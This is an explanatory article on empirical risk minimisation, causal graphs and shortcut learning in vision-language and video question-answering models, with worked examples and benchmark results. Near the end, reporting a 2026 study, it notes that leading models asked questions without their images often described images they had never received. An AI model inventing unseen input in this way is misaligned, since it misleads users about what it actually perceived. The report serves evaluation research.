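# Empirical risk minimisation and causal objectives in learning to align vision with language

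## What are empirical risk minimisation and visual-linguistic alignment?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle of choosing, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Visual-linguistic alignment is the match a model makes between parts of an image or video and the related words. Both apply to vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, either to compare them or to generate text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, divides a typical one into three parts: a visual encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens; a language model, which reads and writes text; and a fusion mechanism, which makes the visual tokens available to the language model.

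Much of the argument about ERM concerns the use of these models for question answering. In visual question answering, the model answers a written question about an image. Video question answering (VideoQA) replaces the image with a video, so the evidence for the answer may lie in a few seconds of a minute-long clip.

### Risk and empirical risk

Write $x$ for an input, here a video with a question, and $y$ for the correct answer. A model $f_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The risk is the expected loss over the distribution $P$ from which inputs and answers come:

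$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows $P$. What developers do have is a training set of $n$ examples, and the average loss on those examples is the empirical risk:

$$\hat R_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

ERM picks the $\theta$ that minimises the second quantity instead of the first. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, from the early 1990s, stated the conditions under which this works. The examples must come independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them relative to the flexibility of the set of candidate models. Then the empirical risk is close to the true risk for every candidate, and the model with the lowest training error is nearly the best overall. With too few examples, a model can overfit, meaning that it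 reaches zero training error but is still often wrong on new inputs. Developers check for this by holding back some of the data as a test set.

The guarantee extends only to new examples from the same $P$. Developers usually meet this condition by pooling their data, shuffling it and splitting it at random. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that data are not shuffled in nature. They cite NIST, a collection of handwritten digits from different writers under different conditions. The popular MNIST version mixes the writers so that the training and test sets resemble each other. This makes Vapnik's assumption roughly true of the benchmark, but it discards information about which features of a digit stay the same across writers.

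### Cross-entropy and next-token training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering*, describe ERM as the learning objective of most leading VideoQA models of the time, usually with one of two losses: cross-entropy, or the hinge loss, which asks the correct answer to outscore the wrong ones by a set margin. A model trained with cross-entropy assigns a probability to every candidate answer. For a video $v$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$, the cross-entropy loss is

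$$\ell = -\log p_\theta(a \mid v, q)$$

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Averaging this loss over the training set gives an empirical risk with one particular choice of $\ell$. Minimising this risk is the method of maximum likelihood, which Vapnik lists among the classical cases of ERM. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it is the same whether the remaining probability went to a near-synonym or to an absurd answer.

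Newer vision-language models write their answers out instead of choosing from a list. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each prediction depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. The loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\ell = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid v, q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Summing the loss over tokens gives the same objective as computing it on the whole answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.4 as a whole, and the loss is 0.92 whether it is computed on the whole answer or summed over the tokens. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes ordinary language-model training in this form, as maximum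 likelihood over a corpus. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) equates the summed cross-entropy with the empirical risk of the sample.

For models that handle images, it matters which tokens count towards the loss. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open visual assistant LLaVA, computes the loss only on the assistant's answers and the marker for where to stop. The model uses the image and the question to make its predictions but never has to predict them. As *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, developers can also adapt a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs and so is not ERM on a fixed set of examples.

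### Contrastive training

The other common way to train on images and text is contrastive training, which doesn't use questions and answers. It starts from pairs, typically a picture and its caption, and draws matching representations together while pushing mismatched ones apart. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known model of this type, CLIP. Given a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, CLIP is trained to predict which of the $N \times N$ possible pairings actually occurred.

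The usual loss is InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Let $s(x_i, t_j)$ be the similarity between the representations of picture $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, and let $\tau$ be a positive constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. Then

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x_i,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(s(x_i,t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

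The fraction is the probability the model gives to the true caption of picture $i$ among all the captions in the batch, so InfoNCE is also a cross-entropy, with the captions in the batch as the classes. CLIP adds a corresponding term for matching each caption to its picture. If the model gives every picture-caption pair the same similarity, the loss is $\log B$ in each direction, or about 1.39 for a batch of four.

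Whether contrastive training is ERM depends on what counts as one example. A single pair cannot be the example, because its loss depends on the other items it is compared with. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, treats the whole tuple (an item, its match and a set of non-matches) as one example, assumes that the tuples are independent, and writes contrastive training as ERM over them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*, do much the same for CLIP with batches of a fixed size, and prove that the average batch loss approaches its expected value as the number of batches grows. The independence assumption fails when tuples come from a shared pool, so that one picture can appear in many of them. *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation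 Learning under Non-IID Settings* (2025) treats this case, in which the average loss is a U-statistic (an average over overlapping combinations of the same data) and needs a different analysis. Contrastive training is therefore ERM in a somewhat extended sense, because it minimises average error on a matching task whose difficulty depends on the batch. The scoring can also be unfair, since, as Chen and colleagues observe, two unrelated photographs in a batch may both show a stop sign, and the loss still counts either caption as wrong for the other picture.

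### What alignment means here

Li and colleagues use a short video as their running example. Its first two clips show a running track and its last three show a man jumping. If the question is "What is the man doing?", the correct answer is "jump" and the evidence is in the last three clips. If the question is where the video begins, the answer is on a track and the evidence is in the first two clips. A model with good visual-linguistic alignment connects each question with the relevant clips.

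The causal scene is the part of the visual input that, together with the question, determines the answer, and the complement scene is the rest. Which part is which depends on the question as well as the video. The track belongs to the complement scene for the question about the man but is the causal scene for the question about the opening.

Grounding makes the match explicit by identifying the region or moment that supports an answer. Vo gives the example of a still image and the phrase "the small red cup on the left", where the model has to pick the right object from a set of candidate regions. A person can check that choice, but can't tell from an answer such as "jump" which clips produced it.

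The cross-entropy formula also has no term for clips or regions, since it only compares the model's answer with the one in the training data. If attending to the jump lowers the loss, training may well produce a model that does so, but only as a by-product. A developer who wants more control has to add something to the objective. For example, *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) adds a loss on the model's attention weights, which set how much each visual token contributes to a computation.

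In AI safety, "alignment" usually has a different meaning, the match between an AI system's goals and human values. In work on contrastive training, it often means that the two vectors of a matching pair lie close together. This is nearer to the meaning used here, but the two vectors can represent a whole picture and a whole caption, in which case their closeness doesn't show which part of the picture produced it.

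### Causal graphs

Critics of ERM argue using causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, such as from rain to wet pavement. The graph is an assumption about how the data arise, and it is useful because it implies which variables should be correlated and which should not.

A common cause has arrows to two other variables and makes them correlate. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries, although neither affects the other. A collider is a variable with two arrows coming in. It creates no correlation between its causes until someone selects on it. If a curator keeps only videos that are sharp or funny, every blurry video in the collection is funny, so sharpness and humour are now correlated even if they were unrelated before. Anyone who assembles a dataset makes selections of this kind, often without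 noticing.

A backdoor path between two variables is a route through the graph that starts with an arrow *into* the first, such as ice-cream sales ← hot weather → burglaries. An open backdoor path makes the two variables correlate even if the first has no effect on the second. Holding the common cause fixed closes the path and makes the variables conditionally independent, so among days of equal temperature, ice-cream sales don't help predict the number of burglaries. The notation is $A \perp B \mid C$, read as "$A$ is independent of $B$ given $C$".

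An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, closing every ice-cream stand in a city for a week would not change the number of burglaries. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ after *seeing* $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ after *setting* $x$.

ERM on observed data uses the first of these. A model can lower its average error by forecasting burglaries from ice-cream sales, and it does well as long as the weather drives both. In the week of the closure, it wrongly predicts few burglaries. The link between sales and burglaries is a spurious correlation, one that fails when the process generating the data changes. Li and colleagues suspect that the complement scene in VideoQA is linked to the answer in the same way, since their graph has no arrow from the scene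 to the answer.

### Environments, shortcuts and out-of-distribution tests

An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, in which spurious correlations have a particular strength. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures might show green pasture, in another 90%. The shape of a cow is the same in both places while the strength of its link with grass varies, and this variation is the clue that invariant risk minimisation, the remedy they propose, tries to exploit. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution and hence its own risk $R^e$. As the target for a model that should cope with new conditions they take the worst case over all environments, including ones nobody has sampled:

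$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(\theta) = \max_{e}\, R^e(\theta)$$

ERM lowers an average over the environments in the training set, which can be small while this maximum is large.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, since the network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three score well on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters broke the link between object and position, the network did no better than random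 guessing, which showed that it had used position.

That second experiment was an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the test data had different statistics from the training data. Such a test reveals only the shortcuts that fail when the data changes in that way. On pictures with objects of random size, pixel counting would have failed, but the position rule would still have worked. Someone also has to decide beforehand which rule is the intended one, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this choice is subjective.

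The critics argue that a vision-language model's low average error, on either the training set or a test set from the same distribution, does not show that the model used the right part of its input. A model may answer "jump" because of the jump or because of something that usually came with jumping in the training videos, and it can get the same score on such a test set either way.

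## Why can low average error come from the wrong part of the input?

Li and colleagues blame the objective itself. In their account, ERM rewards a model for any statistical link between the video-question pair and the answer, so the model has no reason to separate the causal scene from the complement scene. Their main example is the running track. For each answer $a$ they compute its local mutual information with "track" scenes,

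$$\mathrm{LMI}(\text{track},a)=P(\text{track},a)\,\log\frac{P(a\mid \text{track})}{P(a)}$$

which is large when the scene and the answer occur together often, and more often than chance would produce. Most videos with a track turn out to go with the answer "race". A model trained on such data then answers "race" when asked what the man in the jumping video is doing. The scores describe the dataset, so they establish that a shortcut from tracks to "race" was available. One wrong answer is thin evidence that the model took it.

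A second paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, *Equivariant and Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (2022), restates the complaint by saying that ERM takes the video content "as a whole", since its loss has no term for individual scenes. Li's doctoral thesis, *Causality Model for Semantic Understanding on Videos* (2023), treats the example as a case of data imbalance, since people film races on tracks more often than jumps. It also says a model can take the shortcut at two levels, by relying on the opening frames, which show only the track, or on the track as an object in the frames that show the jump.

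### The causal graph of VideoQA

The argument rests on a graph with five variables: the video $V$, the question $Q$, the causal scene $C$, the complement scene $T$ and the answer $A$. Arrows run from $V$ to both $C$ and $T$, because the video consists of the two. Another arrow runs from $Q$ to $C$, because the question settles which part of the video matters. The answer has two causes, $C$ and $Q$. A dashed line between $C$ and $T$ stands for any further dependence between them:

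$$C \leftarrow V \rightarrow T,\qquad V \rightarrow C \leftarrow Q,\qquad C \rightarrow A \leftarrow Q,\qquad C \dashleftarrow\!\dashrightarrow T$$

In their supplement, Li and colleagues say the dashed line can mean that the scenes are unrelated, that one causes the other, or that they share a common cause. Their example of a common cause is a kitchen in which a woman is talking. Kitchens appear with the answer "cook" much more often than with "talk", so a model that relies on the kitchen outputs "cook".

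The graph has no arrow from $T$ to $A$, so any correlation between them must come from an indirect path. We can check these paths one at a time. Fixing a variable along a path closes the path, unless the variable is a collider, in which case fixing it opens the path.

- $T \leftarrow V \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$ is open to begin with. Fixing $C$ closes it.
- $T \leftarrow V \rightarrow C \leftarrow Q \rightarrow A$ has a collider at $C$, so it starts out closed. Fixing $C$ opens it, and fixing $Q$ as well closes it again.
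- Paths that start along the dashed line also pass through $C$, and fixing both $C$ and $Q$ closes all of them.

With both variables fixed, no open path remains:

$$A \perp T \mid C, Q$$

If the question and the jump stay the same, the answer stays "jump", even if someone replaces the track with clouds or the sea.

Of the first two paths, only the first makes $T$ and $A$ spuriously correlated. The second carries no correlation until we condition on $C$, which is why the independence requires conditioning on $Q$ as well as $C$. Li and colleagues describe both as backdoor paths that create a spurious correlation, but the error is harmless because one open path is enough for a correlation. The graph in the second paper, which calls $T$ the environment scene, adds an arrow from $Q$ to that scene. This opens another path through the question, but the same independence holds because a VideoQA model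 always receives the question.

Leaving out the arrow from the complement to the answer assumes that the complement did not influence how the answers were produced. Two of the three datasets in these papers, MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, contain questions and answers that software generated from human captions. Someone captioning a blurry clip may well use the track to decide what the man is doing, and then the complement does influence the answer. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) make the same exception for labelled photographs in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They think that the object alone determines the label in most datasets with human labels, but that labellers can use the background when the object is blurred.

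### What ERM would learn from unlimited data

Suppose the graph is right, and suppose also that $C$ can be computed from $V$ and $Q$. Given the question, the whole video then carries the same information as the pair $(C,T)$, so

$$P(A\mid V,Q)=P(A\mid C,T,Q)=P(A\mid C,Q)$$

The second step follows from the independence in the graph. Cross-entropy training targets the left-hand side, because the expected loss on a given video and question is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data covering every combination of scenes, and a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, the minimiser of the risk does not depend on the complement. So the independence that Li and colleagues use to argue against ERM also implies that ERM, in this ideal case, produces the result they want.

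This is a known result in image classification. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that if a stable feature fully determines the label, the best predictor on the training distribution is also the best one where the shortcut is stronger or weaker. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper on invariant risk minimisation with a dialogue in which two fictional students reach a similar view. They reason that human annotators produce labels by looking at pixels, so the link from pixels to labels is often stable and ERM has "great chances of succeeding". This reasoning does not apply to an X-ray paired with a biopsy result, because nobody derived that result from the image.

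Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change in frequency and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, find that under covariate shift the two methods converge to the same solution and need similar amounts of data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) goes further for a large set of problems in which the model family contains the true conditional distribution. It proves that maximum likelihood on the training data alone finds the best predictor for the test distribution, and that no algorithm can beat its error rate by more than a constant factor. Up to logarithmic factors, the error falls as

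$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal I_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where each $\mathcal I$ is a Fisher information matrix, a measure of how much one example reveals about the parameters. The numerator is large when the test distribution depends on parameters about which training examples reveal little. Jumps on tracks could be such a case, so a model may need very many videos before the guarantee is worth much.

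The failure that Li and colleagues describe must therefore have another cause. At least four are possible: features that lose part of the causal scene, too few examples that break the correlation, combinations that never occur in training, and the bias of gradient descent towards simple features.

### When the features lose part of the causal scene

A VideoQA model works from features extracted from $V$, not from $V$ itself. Li and colleagues reduce each video to 16 clips, then use pretrained networks to turn each clip into a vector of 4,096 numbers. If those vectors don't distinguish a jump from a stride, $C$ can't be computed from them, and the equality above fails.

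Suppose the answer is "jump" in half the videos and "race" in the other half. The encoder reads the action correctly in 80% of videos. The background matches the answer in 90%, where a match means a track for "race" and any other background for "jump". Given the answer, these mismatches are independent of the encoder's errors. In the reversed test, the background matches the answer in only 10% of videos.

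| Reading of the action | Background | Training videos | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Matches the answer | 72% | 8% |
| Right | Suggests the other answer | 8% | 72% |
| Wrong | Matches the answer | 18% | 2% |
| Wrong | Suggests the other answer | 2% | 18% |

The two cues disagree in the middle rows, which make up 26% of the training videos. The background is right in 69% of these videos (18 of the 26 percentage points), so the best predictor follows the background whenever the cues disagree. When they agree, both cues give the same answer, so the predictor in effect always follows the background. It scores 90% in training and 10% in the reversed test, while a predictor that used only the action would score 80% in both.

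Cross-entropy gives the same ranking. The best predictor, which uses the background, has an average loss of about 0.25, while the action-only predictor has a loss of 0.50. A developer who selects models by training loss, or by loss on a random test split, will therefore always choose the predictor that uses the background. In the reversed test, that predictor's loss rises to about 1.5, while the action-only predictor's loss stays at 0.50.

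More data of the same kind would not change these numbers, because they already describe the exact minimiser. ERM is also right to use the background as long as the correlation holds, because the background supplies information that the encoder has lost, and a model that ignored it would answer more questions wrongly. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues show more generally that ERM stays biased however much data it has when the shift involves a confounder or inputs that are effects of the label. Colored MNIST, the best-known test for invariant risk minimisation, creates the same situation by making a digit's colour a better guide to the label than its shape.

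A perfect encoder reads the action correctly in every video, so the background adds no information. The best predictor then ignores the background, has zero loss, and scores 100% in both training and the reversed test. If the encoder is right 95% of the time, the best predictor follows the encoder's reading of the action even when the background disagrees, so it scores 95% in both settings. The background still affects its confidence, which is 99% when the two cues agree and 68% when they don't.

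A better encoder is thus one remedy, and it requires no causal methods. But trained models also use backgrounds in tasks where the causal feature is fully readable, and the remaining three causes are attempts to explain why.

### When few examples break the correlation

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks that they designed to be easy. The causal features determine the label completely, their distribution never changes, and the background takes one of two values, $+1$ or $-1$, independently of the causal features once the label is fixed. The models are linear. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent on the usual losses converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. (The margin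 is the model's score, counted as positive if it favours the correct label.)

The small weights are what make the background attractive. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to fit all the training examples from the causal features alone, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed to fit just the minority that break the correlation. On the image data that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, the required size grows with the number of examples, so $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much the smaller of the two. It is then cheaper to classify the majority by the background and to spend the causal weights on the exceptions. Writing $r=\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, they prove that the weight on the background satisfies

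$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r=0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the background reduces the margin by at least 1.2, so an example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r$ is 1 and the weight has to be zero. The theorem relies on the observation that the weights grow. Nagarajan and colleagues guess that they grow because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

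In a simple experiment of this type, Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each. One coordinate equals the label, one is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes over the training data. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so poor optimisation does not explain the low accuracy.

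The model managed this by memorising the roughly 100 training examples that broke the correlation, fitting them through accidental patterns in their noise. In $d$ dimensions, the memorised patterns raise the margins of these exceptions in proportion to $d$ but disturb the other examples only in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so with many noise coordinates the model can fit the exceptions with little effect on the other examples. It got only about 30% of new exceptions right, because their noise was different. Puli and colleagues prove that max-margin classifiers behave this way when the exceptions are few and the shortcut is large enough, even if the model has fewer parameters than there are examples.

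They also show that the training data are only part of the cause of shortcut use. In the same setting, with fewer dimensions than examples, any linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin uses only the stable feature. Losses that push the margins towards equality reduced shortcut use in several image and text tasks without changing the training data.

Some indirect evidence comes from VideoQA. Li and colleagues found that their training method raised accuracy by 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points on MSVD-QA, which has 50,000 question-answer pairs, and by 1.4 to 2.0 points on MSRVTT-QA, which has 243,000. They attribute the smaller gain on MSRVTT-QA to its size, reasoning that a model that has seen more videos depends less on shortcuts. That fits the theory, although two datasets can differ in many ways besides size.

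### When combinations are absent from training

In the extreme case, the training data contain no exceptions. If no training video shows a jump on a track, the training loss doesn't constrain the model's answer for one. Answering by the action and answering by the background both give zero loss. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to play chess or learn to follow arrows. Both work perfectly on the games in the book, and adding a second book with the same arrows would not change that.

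A classifier can rely on a spurious feature and still make no training errors, even when the training data include every combination of the familiar feature values. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues describe a task with a causal feature and a spurious one, each equal to 0 or 1, where the label is the causal feature. All four combinations occur in training. A classifier that gives the causal feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.5, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds 0.75, gets all four right. But if the spurious feature takes the unseen value $-2$, the total for a true "yes" is 0 and the classifier gets it wrong. Infinitely many classifiers have zero training error in this task, and only the one that gives the spurious feature no weight is safe against every such change. Collecting data from more environments with the same four combinations doesn't rule out any of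 these classifiers.

The causal scene can also fall outside the range seen in training, for example if every jump in training is a long jump and the test has pole vaults. For linear classification, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee success. Arjovsky and colleagues see no reason, without prior knowledge, to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs that its training environments together cover. This limit applies to learning in general, not only to ERM.

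### When training favours the simpler feature

When several rules fit the training data, training leads to one of them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) study which one in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call a feature simpler if classifying by it takes a boundary with fewer straight pieces, so a feature that one cut can separate is simpler than one whose classes alternate in several bands. To find out which features a trained network uses, they shuffle one feature's values across examples and measure the change in accuracy.

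In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph below it. A zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their performance, but shuffling the digits destroyed it. The photographs were usable too, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks without digits. On artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to determine the label, a network used only the simple feature.

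The bias can reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time, together with complex features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% accuracy on new data. When the experimenters removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%. ERM as a principle favours the complex features here, because they give a lower risk, but the search for the minimiser failed. The distinction matters because critics of "ERM" usually mean ERM as gradient descent carries it out.

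These datasets were built to have features of known simplicity, and Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such evidence was semi-synthetic because there was no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews further evidence, including the finding that a linear classifier can account for most of what a network learns early in training.

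In the thesis, Li adopts the hypothesis that models trained with ERM learn superficial patterns first. This is at least plausible for VideoQA, because a single frame is enough to recognise a track, while recognising a jump usually takes several. The supporting evidence is mixed. In their first paper, Li and colleagues found that their method helped more with appearance features than with motion features, and inferred that static scenes carry more of the bias. In their second paper, the gains were similar for both.

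Pezeshki and colleagues explain how a feature that a network learns early can block the others. Under cross-entropy, the strength of the training signal from an example is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the correct answer. Once the network has used the track to reach $p=0.99$ on most "race" videos, the signal from each of those videos is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was at $p=0.5$, so the network learns hardly anything more from them about what running looks like. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of it for very wide networks with two coupled features, where strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to the other.

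They also tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images showed blond men. An ordinarily trained network scored 94.6% on average and 40.4% on the worst group. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps confident examples from dominating the training, raised the worst group to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. The penalty had four settings that needed tuning, so the comparison slightly favours it. But both runs used the same data, which suggests that much of the failure came from the training dynamics. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation, the neglect of weaker features, protects against overfitting if the dominant feature is still predictive at test time.

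A classifier can also rely on the background because gradient descent is slow to correct its early steps. Nagarajan and colleagues examine a task with just four kinds of example, on which the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. Gradient descent should eventually reach that classifier. At the start, however, all examples influence the update equally, and if the background agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of them, the first steps increase its weight in proportion to $2p-1$. The background's relative influence then shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. To test this on neural networks, they copied the majority examples in a balanced image dataset until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The networks relied more on the spurious feature, even though the copies added no new images.

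Nagarajan and colleagues also prove the converse for their easy linear tasks, that gradient descent doesn't use the background if the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset and the background is uncorrelated with the label in training. They expect other kinds of failure in realistic tasks and doubt that one remedy will fix them all.

### Why attention inherits the problem

It may seem that attention solves this, since a model could put most of its attention weight on the jump. But the weights come from the same training. Let $v_k$ be the vector for clip $k$, $\alpha_k$ its attention weight, and $h=\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$ the summary from which the model predicts the answer. The gradient for the weight is

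$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha_k}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\cdot v_k$$

so training raises the weight of a clip if moving the summary towards that clip lowers the loss. Whether the clip belongs to the causal scene makes no difference, except through the loss. Suppose that, in the example with two answers, the model could attend either to the action or to the background. Attending to the action gives an average loss of 0.50 and attending to the background 0.33, so training favours the background. With a perfect encoder the action would give a loss of zero, and the ideal attention weights would be on the jump. Attention therefore works under the same conditions as ERM itself.

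Ordinary attention is also soft, so every clip keeps some weight and the track stays in the mixture even when the jump dominates. Li and colleagues replaced it with a hard choice that assigns each clip either to the causal scene or to the complement. When they trained this selector with the answer loss alone, accuracy hardly improved. On MSVD-QA, it fell from 36.1% to 36.0% with their own model and from 34.6% to 33.3% with an older one, and on MSRVTT-QA it rose by 0.4 and 0.7 points. They argue that the selector cannot find the causal scene without labels for individual clips, so their full method adds other losses. Even a perfect choice of clips would leave one shortcut in place, because the clips of the jump also show the track.

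## How much do trained vision-language models rely on shortcuts, and does scale help?

A model can find shortcuts in the question as well as in the image. It may answer "white" because most colour questions in its training data have that answer, or "race" because the image shows a track. Withholding the image shows how often the model can answer correctly from the question alone. To test whether a model relies on the track, researchers need images in which the track suggests one answer and the action suggests another.

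### Question-only models and VQA-CP

The oldest test is to train a model on questions and answers without images. On VQA v1, an early dataset of questions about photographs, a question-only model got 48% right. The winner of the 2016 competition, which was also given the photographs, got 61%. *Making the V in VQA Matter* introduced a second version, VQA v2, which pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers. A question-only model gives the same answer for both, so it can be right about only one. It still got 43% on VQA v2, against 60% for the competition winner.

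Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, pointed out that the training and test questions in both versions still have similar answer frequencies, so a model that has memorised those frequencies does well on the test. They rearranged the data into new splits called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions that share the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the…" questions with the answer "white", and put each group entirely into training or entirely into the test. The most frequent answer to "What sport…" questions became tennis in training and skiing in the test. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, and most of the test answers are also common in training, though as answers to questions with other openings.

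| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2 | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| The same network with an image summary | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| Stacked Attention Network | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Neural Module Network | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| 2016 competition winner | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The four models that received images lost between 23 and 32 points. They scored 34% to 41% on yes/no questions, which is worse than chance, so they must have been relying on the training frequencies and not just failing to interpret the photographs. The simplest of the four lost the most, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the others did better because they had stronger visual processing, such as attention.

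VQA-CP is a harsh test because it removes whole combinations of question type and answer from training. If a model saw no colour questions with the answer "black" in training, a large drop on those questions doesn't show how well it would do if they had merely been rare.

The dataset became a standard benchmark for remedies, although later critics found flaws in how researchers used it. It is less suited to today's models because they learn from web-scale data with unknown answer frequencies. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that a deliberately unbalanced training set is of little use for evaluating a model already trained on other data.

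### Withholding the image from current models

Researchers now usually take a trained model and remove the image at test time. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 232 school science questions. Each question came with an image, answer options and a written hint.

| | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
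| With the image | 92.7% | 81.9% |
| Without the image | 68.1% | 57.3% |

The model could answer more than half of the questions from the question and options alone. Adding the image raised accuracy by 24.6 points, or 57 questions, with or without the hint.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found heavier reliance on text. They gave four leading models from late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images or any mention that they were missing. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% depending on the benchmark. They often described images they had not been given. When the researchers instead told one of the models, GPT-5.1, that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried.

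They also trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and options evidently reveal a lot about the correct answers, so a model trained on this dataset can lower its loss without using the X-rays.

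Other tests from 2026 show a larger role for the image:

- *KMMMU* (2026) is a benchmark of Korean questions from many disciplines. Its text-only test kept the questions and answer options and removed the images.
- Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images with questions from existing benchmarks and withheld the images from six open models.
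- *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) compares 28 models on 1,116 science questions with and without images.
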